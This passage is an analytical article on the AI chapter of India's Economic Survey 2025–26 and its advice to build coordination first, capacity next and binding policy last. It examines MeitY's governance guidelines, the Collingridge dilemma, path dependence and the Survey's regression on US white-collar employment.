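# India's Economic Survey 2025–26 and its plan for sequencing AI policy

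## The Economic Survey and Indian AI policy in January 2026

The Economic Survey is the Indian finance ministry's yearly review of the economy. Finance Minister Nirmala Sitharaman tabled the 2025–26 edition in Parliament on January 29, 2026, according to *Economic Survey 2025-26*, a summary by the independent group PRS Legislative Research. In chapter 14, *Evolution of the AI Ecosystem in India*, the ministry's economists advise the government on the order of its steps on artificial intelligence. The objective, they write in paragraph 14.90, is to "build coordination first, capacity next, and binding policy leverage last". They want India to avoid "premature lock-ins or regulatory overreach".

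The Economic Survey 2025–26 frames the challenge as how and when to regulate AI. It uses "binding policy leverage" to mean obligations that the state can enforce, as opposed to guidance and incentives. A lock-in is an early choice that has become too costly to reverse. The Survey's main example is early adopters abroad that expanded AI with cheap capital and little regulation, and now have energy-intensive systems and large financial commitments, with uncertain revenue to pay for them. The Survey also warns against regulatory overreach, because audits, disclosures and protection against liability impose fixed costs that a large company can absorb but a start-up may not. It acknowledges that too little regulatory clarity also does harm, by undermining trust and slowing adoption in fields such as health care and finance.

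The Economic Survey places policies such as subsidised computing, shared datasets and incentives for companies early in its plan, and most of the enforceable law late. Some press coverage simplified the last step, including ThePrint's *'Bottom-up, application-focused'—Economic Survey on how AI should be deployed in India* (2026), which described a roadmap that ends with "drafting policy last".

### Who writes the Survey, and what force it has

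The finance ministry's Economic Division prepares the Survey under the Chief Economic Adviser, according to LevelUp IAS's *Economic Survey 2025-26*, a guide for civil-service candidates. V. Anantha Nageswaran held that post in January 2026, according to Outlook Business' *Economic Survey 2026 LIVE* (2026). The Survey began in 1950–51 as part of the budget, but the finance minister now tables it shortly before the budget. Parliament votes on the budget's tax and spending proposals, while the Survey offers analysis and advice that no ministry has to follow.

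The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) is the lead ministry for AI adoption and regulation, while bodies such as the Reserve Bank of India, the central bank, enforce the rules in their own sectors. Nageswaran's staff can therefore recommend an order of steps, but they cannot set MeitY's timetable or draft its rules. The finance ministry has more influence over AI policy through the budget, which the government's AI programmes depend on.

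The preface to the Ministry of Finance's *Economic Survey 2025-26* (2026) presents the AI chapter as one of three special essays on medium- and long-term questions, alongside essays on Indian cities and the capacity of the state. The preface also treats AI as a financial danger. In the worst of its three scenarios for the world economy in 2026, to which the Survey gives a probability of 10–20%, financial, technological and geopolitical shocks amplify one another, and a correction in heavily indebted AI infrastructure tightens credit across markets. The Survey says the economic damage could exceed that of the 2008 financial crisis. The probabilities are judgements, and the preface contains no model behind them, but they help explain why a chapter on technology policy gives so much room to debt, energy and dependence on foreign suppliers.

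### From preparedness to deployment

The previous Survey, the Ministry of Finance's *Economic Survey 2024-25* (January 2025), also had a chapter on AI and employment, titled "Labour in the AI Era: Crisis or Catalyst?". The Survey's preface presented the chapter as a tentative attempt at some hypotheses and suggested that part of the fear about lost jobs might be misplaced. A year later, the *Economic Survey 2025-26* described the chapter's focus as preparedness, meaning whether India had the skills, data, infrastructure and institutions that AI would require.

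The Economic Survey justifies the change of focus by pointing to the spread of AI. In a survey of 1,993 organisations by the consultancy McKinsey, 88% used AI in at least one business function in 2025, up from 72% the year before and 55% in 2023. Of the users, 31% were extending AI across the whole organisation and only 7% had fully deployed it. McKinsey's respondents come from around the world, so the figures are weak evidence about Indian firms. They do suggest that many organisations had begun to use AI but had not yet built their operations around it, which is the stage when advice about the order of steps is most useful.

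In the new chapter, the economists ask what India should build at home and what it should buy from abroad, and what the state should regulate early and what it should deliberately leave to develop. They call passively consuming other countries' AI the riskiest position. But they regard India's late start as an advantage, because the country can learn from commitments that others now find hard to undo.

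The reluctance to regulate is older than this interest in deployment. The Economic Survey 2024–25 made deregulation the theme of its whole preface, urging governments in India to get out of the way of business, roll back regulation and base what remained on risk. But it made exceptions. It judged that self-regulation of ultra-processed food had failed around the world, and called for strict labels on packets, with enforcement. The office that produces the Survey therefore does not oppose strict regulation in every field, and its case for introducing binding AI rules last has to rest on something particular to AI or to India.

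### The kinds of AI at issue

The government gave the advice on technology more prominence than the advice on sequencing. The Press Information Bureau's *Economic Survey 2025-26* (2026) lists the official AI release under a headline advising India to prefer "decentralised, application-driven systems over capital-intensive frontier models".

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Only a few companies can afford to train one, and the Economic Survey describes trying to catch up with them as too expensive for India. A small model does a defined task, such as reading one type of medical image or answering questions in one language. It needs far less processing power, and some run on an ordinary phone or personal computer.

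Anyone can download and adapt the trained parameters of an open-weight model, which are the numbers that determine its behaviour. Users can reach a closed model only through the company that owns it, and that company can change the model without telling them. Some open-weight models are very large, but the Survey recommends small models and open-weight models together because both reduce the cost of entry.

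Compute is the processing power that developers use to train and run AI. Most of it comes from graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that carry out many calculations in parallel. India imports advanced GPUs, and other countries' export restrictions limit what it can buy.

### The framework already in place

The Economic Survey says that Indian regulation must build on a framework that MeitY released on November 5, 2025, twelve weeks before the Survey. The framework took more than two years to produce. In 2023 the government set up an advisory group under its Principal Scientific Adviser, and a subcommittee of that group wrote the first draft. MeitY published the draft in January 2025 and received more than 2,500 submissions. In July it appointed a committee under Balaraman Ravindran, a professor at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, to review the comments and write the final text.

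The *India AI Governance Guidelines* by Ravindran, Singh, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) contain seven principles, recommendations under six headings, an action plan, and advice for companies and regulators. They create no new legal duties. Under one principle, "Innovation over Restraint", regulators should put responsible innovation ahead of caution, other things being equal.

The committee concluded that India did not need a separate AI law "at this stage", given the current assessment of risks. Existing statutes cover many of the likely harms. For example, the Information Technology Act and the criminal code apply to a person who uses a deepfake to impersonate someone, and data protection law applies to a company that trains a model on personal data without consent. When MeitY released the text, its secretary, S. Krishnan, said in the Press Information Bureau's *MeitY Unveils India AI Governance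 Guidelines under IndiaAI Mission* (2025): "Our focus remains on using existing legislation wherever possible."

The committee also found gaps in the law. The Information Technology Act of 2000 defines "intermediary" broadly enough to include telecom companies, search engines and cyber cafes. Intermediaries have immunity for content that other people post, so long as they do not select or modify it. A system that writes the content itself does not seem to qualify, and the Act leaves its developer's duties unclear. The law against prenatal sex selection was written without AI models that analyse radiology images in mind, and someone could misuse these models to determine the sex of a foetus.

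Ravindran and colleagues recommended targeted amendments for gaps of this kind. Their action plan starts with new institutions and a review of the law, moves on to common standards and amendments, and leaves new laws for emerging risks to the long term. The finance ministry's sequence had a close precedent in MeitY's framework. Both also depend on enforcement. The committee said openly that existing laws protect people only if regulators enforce them promptly and consistently, and Indian regulators have limited capacity.

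The government preferred to rely on existing law, but it still made binding rules. By mid-February 2026, the Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026) had listed new rules on AI-generated and deepfake content, with faster takedown deadlines. Such rules are subordinate legislation, which ministries issue under an Act that Parliament has already passed. Later in 2026, the government moved towards an AI law.

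In January 2026 the institutions were less developed than the principles, and the coordination that was supposed to come first had barely begun. Ravindran's committee had proposed an AI Governance Group, in which ministries and regulators would coordinate policy under the Principal Scientific Adviser, and a Technology and Policy Expert Committee to advise it. The government did not form the coordinating body until April, when it named it the AI Governance and Economic Group (AIGEG). Official texts also disagreed about whether the AI Safety Institute, which was meant to analyse risks and test models, already existed. The committee called it "recently established", but twelve weeks later the Economic Survey still described it as a proposed institute.

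The government has been building public AI capacity since March 2024, when it launched the IndiaAI Mission with an initial budget of about Rs 10,300 crore ($1.3 billion) over five years. The programme funds shared computing, datasets, Indian models, skills and safety research, to give start-ups and researchers resources that few of them could afford alone. By the end of August 2025 it offered 38,231 GPUs at subsidised rates and supported four start-ups in building Indian foundation models, the large general models that developers adapt to many uses. Its data platform, AIKosh, grew from 1,500 datasets at that point to more than 9,500 by February 2026, while the official GPU count was still a little over 38,000, against a target of 100,000. Much of the additional capacity that the economists want would come from extending this programme.

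The other important instrument was the Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023 (DPDP Act), which governs how companies collect and process such data. Parliament passed it in August 2023, but it could not take effect without rules, which were still in draft when the Guidelines came out. The government issued the final rules in mid-November 2025 and phased them in, so most of the duties on companies had not yet started when Sitharaman tabled the Survey. The Survey nevertheless proposes using the Act early, through subordinate legislation on data for AI training, which is the main exception to its rule that binding measures come last.

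### The advisory of March 2024

India had already taken one binding step too soon. In a March 2024 advisory, MeitY told companies to get the government's permission before deploying certain AI models in India, to prevent algorithmic discrimination and the spread of deepfakes, and to comply immediately. The advisory jolted the industry and met sharp criticism, according to *India's Advance on AI Regulation* (Mohanty and Sahu, 2024), a study for the think tank Carnegie India. The ministry withdrew it and issued a replacement without the permission requirement.

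The episode is the nearest Indian example of the overreach the economists have in mind, but it is a poor example of lock-in, because the ministry could cancel an advisory far more easily than Parliament could repeal a statute. The advisory's origin may matter more. One official told Mohanty and Sahu that it reflected another agency's influence and had not been MeitY's idea. Outsiders cannot check this account because the two researchers granted their interviewees anonymity. If it is accurate, the mistake arose partly because agencies had no settled way to resolve disagreements, which supports the advice to build coordination first at least as strongly as the advice to put binding rules last.

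The government had sent mixed signals before that. In April 2023 it told Parliament that it was not considering a law on AI. At about the same time, MeitY published a blueprint for a new Digital India Act that mentioned regulating "high-risk AI systems".

Mohanty and Sahu drew on seventeen interviews with officials, executives, lawyers, technologists and scholars, and on several months of discussions. (Mohanty later sat on Ravindran's committee.) They found broad agreement that India did not need a comprehensive AI law for now and that existing regulation could deal with many of the risks. But the people they consulted disagreed about whether self-regulation was enough, which binding rules India needed, and when the government should introduce them.

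## Coordination first, capacity next, binding policy last

The finance ministry's Economic Survey sets out its timing for AI policy in paragraphs 14.90 to 14.95, near the end of the AI chapter. Paragraph 14.90 contains the slogan, and the next five paragraphs divide the work into a first phase, a medium term and a long term.

| Phase | Actions | Instruments | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|---|
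| First phase (14.91–14.92) | Start the institutions already announced; encourage experiments with small and open-weight models for particular sectors; share code, public datasets and computing; categorise data and make large-scale AI training auditable; expand courses that combine study with paid work | IndiaAI Mission; incentives for companies; subordinate legislation under the DPDP Act; existing education laws and budgets | Coordination mechanisms are "functional" and early experimentation "has generated evidence" |
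| Medium term (14.93–14.94) | Expand certified domestic computing; codify obligations for AI companies by scale and sector; extend the AI Safety Institute's work from analysis to testing; set limits for high-risk uses | Easier regulatory treatment and access to public data for large companies that take part voluntarily; codified obligations; existing sector regulators | None stated |
| Long term (14.95) | Reduce India's exposure to shocks in the supply of advanced hardware; adapt labour markets and education | Foreign partnerships and diplomacy; primary schooling and skills programmes | None (final phase) |

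The Economic Survey attaches no dates to these phases, and its only condition comes at the end of the first one. It does not define a functional mechanism, name anyone to judge whether India has one, or specify what the evidence should be about. The last omission matters most. A trial of a crop-advice system will show fairly quickly whether farmers use it, but finding out whether some of them lost a harvest because of bad advice will take longer and require someone to record the losses. Evidence of use is enough to justify expanding an application, but a regulator who is writing obligations needs evidence of harm. The roadmap calls for formal regulation "at the same time" as selective scaling, so both steps depend on the same condition.

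The condition could also reward failure, because if ministries fail to coordinate, the obligations for AI companies stay on hold while the companies keep deploying their systems.

In Box XIV.5, the Economic Survey suggests a more detailed test. Its proposed AI Economic Council, a body for pacing adoption, might sort uses of AI into "deploy now", "pilot" and "defer", based on India's readiness in data, skills, legal frameworks and capacity to absorb changes in jobs. The legal criterion reverses the slogan's order, because a use of AI would have to wait for the law even though the law is supposed to follow evidence from use. Pilots offer a way around this problem, since a small, supervised trial can produce evidence before the government commits itself to a full rollout or a full set of rules.

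### The case for waiting

The Economic Survey argues in paragraphs 14.22 to 14.24 that the fixed costs of compliance weigh most on small companies. To take an invented example, an annual audit costing Rs 50 lakh (Rs 5 million) would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company that earns Rs 500 crore a year, but 10% for a start-up that earns Rs 5 crore. The Survey does not estimate what compliance costs an Indian firm.

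Even if it is correct, the argument about small firms counts more against uniform rules than against early ones, because a government can exempt small companies from the day a rule starts. The Economic Survey proposes something similar in paragraph 14.72, with lighter data rules for start-ups and research institutions. Delay would help small firms more than an exemption only if exemptions failed in practice, for instance because a start-up's customers insisted on the full audit anyway.

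The Economic Survey bases its argument about lock-in (paragraphs 14.34 and 14.97) on early adopters abroad that cannot easily back away from their commitments. Its evidence is mostly financial. It cites a Financial Times report that technology groups had moved $120 billion of data-centre debt off their balance sheets, and points to discussion of government backstops in advanced economies. A company can stop building, so heavy spending is not quite the same as lock-in, but long-term debt does make retreat expensive.

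The Economic Survey blames cheap capital and a "regulatory vacuum" for the early adopters' problems. If weak regulation helped to trap them, their experience is a reason for India to regulate sooner. The argument for waiting works better as advice about public spending. A government can avoid getting stuck with giant data centres by not financing them, which requires no AI law. Ministries that have not agreed what they want computing for may also buy the wrong equipment, which is a good reason to put coordination before capacity. Neither point about spending settles when companies should face binding duties.

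The Survey's last argument is that India can learn from other countries because it is late. The idea goes back at least to 1915, when Thorstein Veblen wrote about Britain's undersized railway wagons and "the penalties of taking the lead", a discussion that the economic historian Paul David drew on in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY* (1985). A latecomer gains if it can see the leaders' mistakes and is still free to choose differently. India can see those mistakes, but its freedom to choose is more limited because it relies on imported chips and the most widely deployed models are closed.

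Being late to regulate AI is also different from being late to build it. Once Indian banks and hospitals use AI systems, any harm happens in India, whoever made the model. The Reserve Bank of India will not learn how a lending model treats borrowers in Bihar from other countries' experience with data centres.

### Where the text departs from the slogan

The roadmap departs from the order in the slogan. Binding rules appear in the first phase, where paragraph 14.92 calls for subordinate legislation under the DPDP Act to make large-scale AI training auditable. Paragraph 14.94 puts the codified obligations for AI companies in the medium term. The long-term phase deals with hardware, labour markets and education and contains no AI regulation, although the slogan places binding policy last. Capacity building also spans the phases, with shared computing and skills programmes beginning at once and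 work on hardware and schooling continuing into the last phase.

Several other mandatory measures have no place in the roadmap at all:

- Paragraph 14.56 calls for transparency reports and product registrations, to track how fast companies deploy AI.
- Under paragraph 14.77, companies would have to keep records of where their data came from and publish impact assessments for high-risk uses.
- Paragraph 14.82 makes publication of safety evaluations a "non-negotiable condition".

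The Economic Survey 2025–26 contradicts itself on when to prohibit certain uses of AI. In paragraph 14.88, it calls for the AI Safety Institute to be "quick to establish rules" on uses that India should restrict, but its roadmap leaves those limits until the medium term.

The chapter's conclusion is even harder to reconcile with "binding policy leverage last". The Survey recommends "sequencing regulation alongside deployment" (paragraph 14.98). It also says that questions of accountability and safety "cannot be deferred" and that regulation must evolve "in parallel with deployment, not in its aftermath" (paragraph 14.100). The chapter's abstract gives yet another order, with experiments first, scaling next, and binding obligations "only where risks and asymmetries are most pronounced", which limits where the state should bind companies as well as when.

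Part of the confusion may come from the word "leverage". Paragraph 14.79 describes access as the state's most effective lever. A company that wanted government datasets, public contracts or a place in a national AI programme would have to accept duties in return. A ministry could enforce such terms without a new statute, so they fall somewhere between an incentive and a law. But a developer with its own data and no government customers can ignore them, and nothing ensures that the riskiest developers will want what the state offers.

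The most coherent reading is that India should use existing Acts to impose enforceable duties early where the risk is high. General obligations would follow once regulators had evidence to support them, and would vary with a company's size and sector. No stage would include an omnibus AI law covering all sectors, which paragraph 14.94 explicitly rejects in favour of oversight by existing regulators. On this reading, "last" describes only the general obligations, a distinction missing from ThePrint's phrase "drafting policy last". MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Economic Survey Urges Reality Check on India's AI Strategy* comes closer to this reading. Its summary stresses opposition to "premature or omnibus" regulation and keeps binding obligations for the areas of greatest risk.

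This reading makes most of the chapter consistent, but it depends on which uses count as high-risk, and the roadmap has no test for that. It also leaves the contradiction over prohibited uses unresolved.

Another problem is the kind of capacity India would build. A different chapter of the Economic Survey, *Building Strategic Resilience and Strategic Indispensability*, considers why state capacity is "the binding constraint today". If officials are the scarce resource, it makes sense to strengthen regulators before giving them more rules to enforce. But the capacity in the AI roadmap consists mainly of computing, datasets and a skilled workforce. Paragraph 14.94 makes existing sector regulators responsible for overseeing AI, yet none of the six paragraphs provides for staff or training for this work. India could complete the capacity step as written and still have regulators who cannot examine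 a model.

The same chapter on the state also takes a less cautious view of timing. The Economic Survey says India's long-term strength depends partly on whether the state can "act under uncertainty" and learn as it implements policy. It describes deregulation as moving officials' effort from low-value policing to coordination and problem-solving. That approach fits a long wait for evidence no better than it fits early rules that a ministry revises as it learns.

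### The Collingridge dilemma

The economists face an old problem, best known from *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) by David Collingridge, a researcher in science and technology studies. He argued that while a technology is young, people could change it easily but do not know enough about its harms to justify doing so. "By the time these consequences are apparent, control has become costly and slow", he wrote, in a passage quoted in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* (Genus and Stirling, 2018). His example was the car. In 1908 governments could have changed its design and use with little trouble, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the lead in petrol. Later generations could see the damage, but by then many other technologies depended on the car and would have had to change with it.

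Collingridge recommended decisions whose mistakes people can discover quickly and undo cheaply. He did not think better forecasts would solve the problem. As Genus and Stirling explain, he also advised keeping several technical options open and, where nobody knows what a remedy would cost, choosing options with low fixed costs. He preferred systems of many small units to those of a few large ones. He found the same signs of inflexibility in nuclear power, high-rise housing, large irrigation schemes and the American space shuttle: long lead times, large units, heavy capital costs and dependence on specialised infrastructure.

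A data centre for training frontier models has all of those features. Collingridge's work therefore strongly supports the Survey's preference for small models that run on local hardware. If a model for reading X-rays in district hospitals turns out badly, the health ministry can replace it without also writing off a power station built to supply it.

Collingridge's advice gives less support to leaving binding rules until last, because an early decision can still be easy to correct, as MeitY's advisory of March 2024 was. His advice is an argument against rules that are hard to change, such as a detailed omnibus law. The Economic Survey uses similar reasoning in paragraph 14.69, where it favours subordinate legislation for data categories because ministries can adapt it without repeatedly amending a statute.

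The same test raises doubts about the slogan's placing of capacity ahead of rules, because subsidised computing is harder to reverse than an advisory. Collingridge described how energy planners built supply for the demand they expected, consumers adjusted to the extra supply, and the forecast then appeared to have been right. Expanding subsidised computing could make demand forecasts appear right in the same way. The roadmap offers some protection against this by delaying the larger expansion until experiments have produced evidence and by leaving companies free to stay out.

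Collingridge's remedy has a weakness that also affects the economists' plan. In *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*, the philosopher Marvin Croy (1996) pointed out that flexibility costs money and that nobody can decide how much to buy without some prediction of the mistakes ahead. A planner in 1908 who could not foresee air pollution could not have worked out the cost of monitoring it either. If the mistakes turn out to be rare or trivial, the money is wasted. Croy rejected the choice between ignorance and hindsight, arguing that people can predict some of the effects of most technologies. The consequences of an electric car in 1990, for example, were far easier to forecast than those of a car in 1908.

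*Social Control of Technological Risks*, a UCLA Law Review article on environmental, health and safety risks, develops the same idea from several decades of experience. Societies have managed risks comparatively well when a new technology caused harm in a familiar way, as with most air pollutants, or when a few competent organisations could build precaution into equipment and routines, as in civil aviation. They have struggled with newly discovered mechanisms of harm, with risks that depend heavily on how people respond to an innovation, and with diffuse, loosely defined technologies.

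AI belongs in more than one of these groups. A model that helps a bank refuse loans can discriminate in ways regulators already understand, but the social effects of a general-purpose assistant used by hundreds of millions of people are much less familiar. The comparison supports setting duties for the lending model early and waiting longer to set general rules for the assistant, which is close to the coherent reading of the roadmap.

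The article also contains some support for waiting. Governments let millions of dirty cars onto the roads before they made manufacturers clean them up, and they did eventually bring the pollution under control. The article counts such cases as successes only if the environment was forgiving, with no sudden collapse or irreversible damage in the meantime. It also describes a bias in what people learn while they wait. The benefits of an innovation tend to be immediate and concrete and to go to identifiable people, while the harms tend to be delayed and diffuse. Experiments with AI will therefore tend to produce evidence of success before evidence of harm, unless someone deliberately looks for the harm.

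### Path dependence

Collingridge explained why control becomes expensive, but the economics of path dependence explains more precisely how. A process is path-dependent when events in the distant past, even accidental ones, can strongly influence its outcome. David's example was the QWERTY keyboard. Its inventor rearranged the keys in the late 1860s and early 1870s to stop the typebars from jamming. At the start of the 1880s, the United States had little more than 5,000 machines with that layout. Rival designs soon removed the technical reason for it, but the industry had still settled on QWERTY by the mid-1890s.

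Touch typing arrived in between, and its inventors adapted it to QWERTY from the beginning. David identified three conditions that together caused the lock-in. A typewriter was of little use without a typist who knew its layout, so the keyboard and the typist's training had to match. The system became cheaper for everyone as more people joined it. And a typist who had learned one layout could not easily switch to another. Manufacturers could change their keyboards easily, so they changed them to suit the typists. By 1905 even firms that had sold a more sensible layout were offering QWERTY as an option. This complicates the argument that India gains by being late, because these manufacturers knew of a better design and still had to adapt to what typists had learned.

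W. Brian Arthur had already shown in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983) how this can happen even when everybody chooses rationally. In his model, buyers arrive in random order and choose between technologies A and B. Half initially prefer A and half prefer B. When returns are increasing, each adopter of a technology makes it more valuable to the next buyer. Suppose a buyer who prefers A values the two technologies at *a* and *b* before anyone has adopted either, and each earlier adopter of a technology adds *r* to its value. That buyer will choose B once B's lead in adopters exceeds (*a* − *b*)/*r*. If *a* − *b* is 10 and *r* is 1, B needs a lead of 11. From then on both groups choose B and its lead can only grow, even if A would have served everyone better in the long run.

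Arthur argued that a small tax or subsidy can tip the market while competing technologies are close, but may achieve nothing once one of them has locked in. This supports starting with incentives, as the roadmap does, but gives little reason to hold stronger measures in reserve. If the incentives fail, mild rules will no longer work by the time the government turns to binding ones.

David's conditions could arise in Indian AI even without a data centre in India. A hospital group might build its software around one company's model, train its staff on that software and store its records in a matching format. Other hospitals would then find it convenient to do the same. The Economic Survey raises this danger in paragraph 14.17, where it recommends open models partly because they reduce dependence on a single vendor. Rules that require interoperability or let customers move their data would address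 the danger directly, and they are easiest to introduce before customers have committed to a vendor.

The Economic Survey 2025–26 ends the chapter by calling for deliberate policy "before path dependence sets in", but it does not suggest how an official could tell that the moment was near. Economists still disagree about how often markets get stuck with a much worse technology, since someone can profit by ending the waste if it is large enough.

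### An illustrative calculation

A simple calculation, using illustrative numbers that come from no source, shows what the decision to wait depends on. Suppose a regulator is considering one rule for one use of AI and is unsure whether India needs it. An unneeded rule causes a loss of 10, from compliance and lost innovation. A needed rule that comes late causes a loss of 40, from harm to the public and changes to systems already in use. The right decision causes no extra loss.

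Let *p* be the probability that India needs the rule. Acting now has an expected loss of 10 × (1 − *p*), and waiting has an expected loss of 40 × *p*. Waiting is better when 40*p* is less than 10(1 − *p*), or when *p* is below 10/50 (20%). If technological lock-in doubles the loss from acting late to 80, the threshold falls to 10/90 (about 11%), so the regulator should act on a weaker suspicion that the rule is needed.

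Lock-in can also raise the threshold. A statute that Parliament finds hard to repeal might double the loss from an unneeded rule to 20. If the loss from acting late stays at 40, waiting would be better until the chance that the rule is needed reaches 20/60, or about 33%. If both losses double, the threshold returns to 20%. A warning against "premature lock-ins" therefore favours waiting only if the rule is harder to undo than the technology. If a ministry can easily withdraw the rule, the loss from an unneeded one might be only 5, and the threshold would be 5/45, or about 11%, even without any lock-in of the technology.

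The calculation so far assumes that a regulator who waits will eventually learn whether India needs the rule, which is unlikely without information from companies. Suppose the regulator has a third option, a light duty on companies to keep records and report incidents. The duty costs 1 whatever happens, but it cuts the cost of acting late from 40 to 20 because the regulator notices trouble sooner.

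| Probability that India needs the rule | Act now | Wait | Wait, with a reporting duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 9.8 | 0.8 | 1.4 |
| 10% | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| 20% | 8 | 8 | 5 |
| 40% | 6 | 16 | 9 |

With these numbers, the reporting duty is the cheapest choice if the probability is between 5% and 30%. The auditability rules that the economists want in the first phase are roughly this type of duty. They bind companies early, and one of their main purposes is to show the authorities what is happening.

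Collingridge would have objected that nobody can estimate *p* when a technology is new. He may well have been right about general-purpose AI, for which a regulator can do little more than check whether the answer changes across a plausible range of values. For some uses, though, *p* is hardly in doubt. The probability that India needs a rule against using scan-reading models for prenatal sex selection, for example, is close to one, so acting now is the cheapest option under every set of costs used here.

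## The employment evidence behind the caution

The harm from acting late on AI depends partly on how quickly it displaces workers. The finance ministry's Economic Survey 2025-26 describes a trade-off between productivity and jobs in paragraphs 14.14 and 14.15. AI raises the return on spending on software and equipment relative to spending on wages, especially in white-collar services. This gives companies that want to cut costs a reason to adopt it fast, and the work they can most easily hand over to it is mostly in low-value services. If adoption is too fast, workers may lose jobs faster than the Indian economy can absorb them, but if the government holds adoption back, companies' productivity may stay low.

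Suppose a support centre in Pune employs 1,000 people and AI lets each of them handle 25% more queries. The old workload now needs only 800 people. But if cheaper service attracts 25% more work, all 1,000 keep their jobs, and if it attracts more than that, the centre hires more people. The effect on jobs depends on whether demand grows as fast as productivity.

The Economic Survey proposes an AI Economic Council to pace the spread of AI. The council would find that hard if binding powers come last, because a company that expects to save money by replacing staff has little reason to delay on a council's advice.

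### The regression in Box XIV.1

The economists looked for early signs of displacement in the United States, whose service-heavy labour market they consider closest to the frontier of AI adoption. They expect India to follow a similar path later. Using monthly data from March 2016 to July 2025, they tried to explain the number of non-supervisory jobs in private professional, business and information services. Their explanatory variables were average hourly wages in the sector, the federal funds rate (the US central bank's main interest rate), consumer prices and S&P's monthly estimate of real (inflation-adjusted) GDP.

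Two more terms are meant to detect a change after the release of ChatGPT in November 2022. The first is a dummy variable that switches from 0 to 1 after December 2022. The second is an interaction term, the dummy multiplied by output, which allows employment to respond to output differently in the two periods.

The economists estimated an autoregressive distributed lag model. Such a model explains this month's employment by employment in earlier months (the autoregressive part) and by the current and earlier values of the other variables (the distributed lags). It suits labour markets because companies take time to hire and dismiss people, so a fall in output in March may still be reducing employment in June. The same estimates also give the level at which employment would settle if the other variables stopped changing. With the published coefficients filled in, this long-run relationship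 is:

*E* = constant + 9.409 × *D* − 0.938 × (*D* × *Y*) + *a* × *Y* + *b* × *W* + *c* × *R* + *d* × *P*

*E* is employment, *D* the dummy, *Y* real output, *W* wages, *R* the interest rate and *P* consumer prices. The box leaves out the constant and the values of *a* to *d*. It also gives results for the rest of the private sector, to check whether the change was common to the whole economy.

| Estimate (standard error in brackets) | Professional, business and information services | Rest of the private sector |
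|---|---|---|
| Long run: dummy | 9.409 (1.556) | 1.90 (1.92) |
| Long run: interaction | −0.938 (0.154) | −0.00795 |
| Short run: dummy | 25.74 (3.74) | 1.58 (0.11) |
| Short run: interaction | −2.572 (0.37) | −0.00007 |
| Error-correction term | −0.217 (0.04) | −0.07 (0.009) |

The error-correction term of −0.217 means that 21.7% of any gap between actual employment and its long-run level closes each month. A gap of 100,000 jobs would shrink to 78,300 after one month and 48,000 after three, so about half of it closes in three months. In the rest of the private sector, only 7% of the gap closes each month, and closing half of it takes about 10 months. White-collar employers therefore seem to adjust their staffing quickly, although the white-collar sector also includes temporary-staffing agencies, which expand and shrink at short notice.

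### Why the positive coefficient is misleading

The economists read the positive dummy as a sign that companies hired or moved staff to install new systems and redesign their services. They cite earlier research in which new technology complemented workers at first. They read the negative interaction as a sign that each unit of growth now creates fewer jobs.

The two coefficients cannot be interpreted separately, because the dummy's total effect on long-run employment is 9.409 − 0.938*Y*. The effect is 9.409 only when *Y* is zero. If *Y* is the logarithm of output in billions of dollars, it is zero for an economy that produces $1 billion a year, and the US economy is more than 20,000 times larger than that.

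The Survey does not calculate where the total effect changes sign, and the box does not state its units. The calculation here assumes that *Y* is the natural log of output in billions of dollars. The total effect is then zero when *Y* equals 9.409/0.938, or about 10.03, which corresponds to output of about $22.7 trillion. The effect is positive below that level and negative above it.

In 2017 prices, US real GDP was about $22 trillion in 2022 and $22.7 trillion in 2023, and it passed $23 trillion in 2024. If employment is also in logs, the model implies a long-run effect on white-collar employment of about +3% when output is $22 trillion, −1% at $23 trillion and −4% at $23.7 trillion, roughly the level of output in mid-2025. If these units are right, the estimates that the economists took as a sign of extra hiring imply fewer white-collar jobs by the end of their sample.

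The assumption about units is plausible because the short-run coefficients give nearly the same turning point, at exp(25.74/2.572) billion, or $22.2 trillion, and because logs of trillions would imply that white-collar employment had risen several hundredfold. But the turning point is sensitive to small changes in the coefficients. If their ratio were 1% higher, it would move from $22.7 trillion to about $25 trillion, and the box does not report how errors in the two estimates are related. The calculation shows that the positive sign is not evidence of a gain in jobs, but it can't be used to date the start of a loss.

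The interaction is also larger than the economists suggest when they write that the labour intensity of output has "marginally declined". Because the variables are in logs, a coefficient of −0.938 means that 1% of extra output now brings almost one percentage point less employment growth than it did before 2023. The box omits *a*, which determines whether jobs in the sector still grow with output.

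The comparison with other sectors also has problems. In the same units, a short-run dummy of 1.58 with almost no interaction would mean that employment in the rest of the private sector rose nearly fivefold. The table also lists negative standard errors for the interactions in that sector, which is impossible. Either the two models use different units or the table contains mistakes, and either way the contrast between the sectors is weaker evidence than the economists suggest.

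### Other causes of a break after 2022

The economists describe their exercise as a search for structural change and twice warn that it does not establish cause. The dummy picks up any change after December 2022 that the other variables do not capture. The interaction has a similar weakness. US output rose through most of the 31 months after the break, so the interaction behaves much like a time trend in that period. Any slow decline in white-collar jobs relative to GDP would make it negative, whatever the cause.

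Interest rates are one candidate. The model includes the federal funds rate, but that rate was below 2.5% for most of the period before the break and rose above 5% in 2023. The estimated effect of high rates therefore rests largely on data from when rates were low. If expensive borrowing hurts technology and consulting firms more than proportionately, the dummy and the interaction capture some of that damage.

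Another possible explanation is the end of the pandemic hiring boom. Technology and business-service firms recruited heavily in 2021 and 2022, and many later found they had too many staff. Restaurants, hospitals and schools were still filling vacancies then. The end of the boom would produce the contrast in Box XIV.1 even if no company had used AI, so the rest of the private sector is a poor control group.

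### What the cited studies found

In paragraph 14.5, the economists cite three studies as "some reassurance in the near term, especially for labour-abundant economies such as India". They summarise one accurately and another less accurately, and they leave out the main result of the third.

The Budget Lab at Yale examined whether the mix of occupations in the US workforce had changed unusually fast in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. Its researchers report in Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse* that the shares of workers in jobs with high, medium and low exposure to AI stayed steady, and that the share of unemployed people coming from exposed jobs did not rise. The mix was changing slightly faster than in the early years of computers and the internet, but the acceleration began before ChatGPT's release. Paragraph 14.5 correctly reports that the study found no discernible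 disruption to the broader labour market.

Box XIV.1 goes further, crediting the Yale study with finding "no net-negative effects of AI on labour demand", but the study did not measure labour demand. Its researchers compared their method to an alarm that would detect a house burning down but might miss a small stove fire. They also said their results were consistent with AI contributing to unemployment among people early in their careers.

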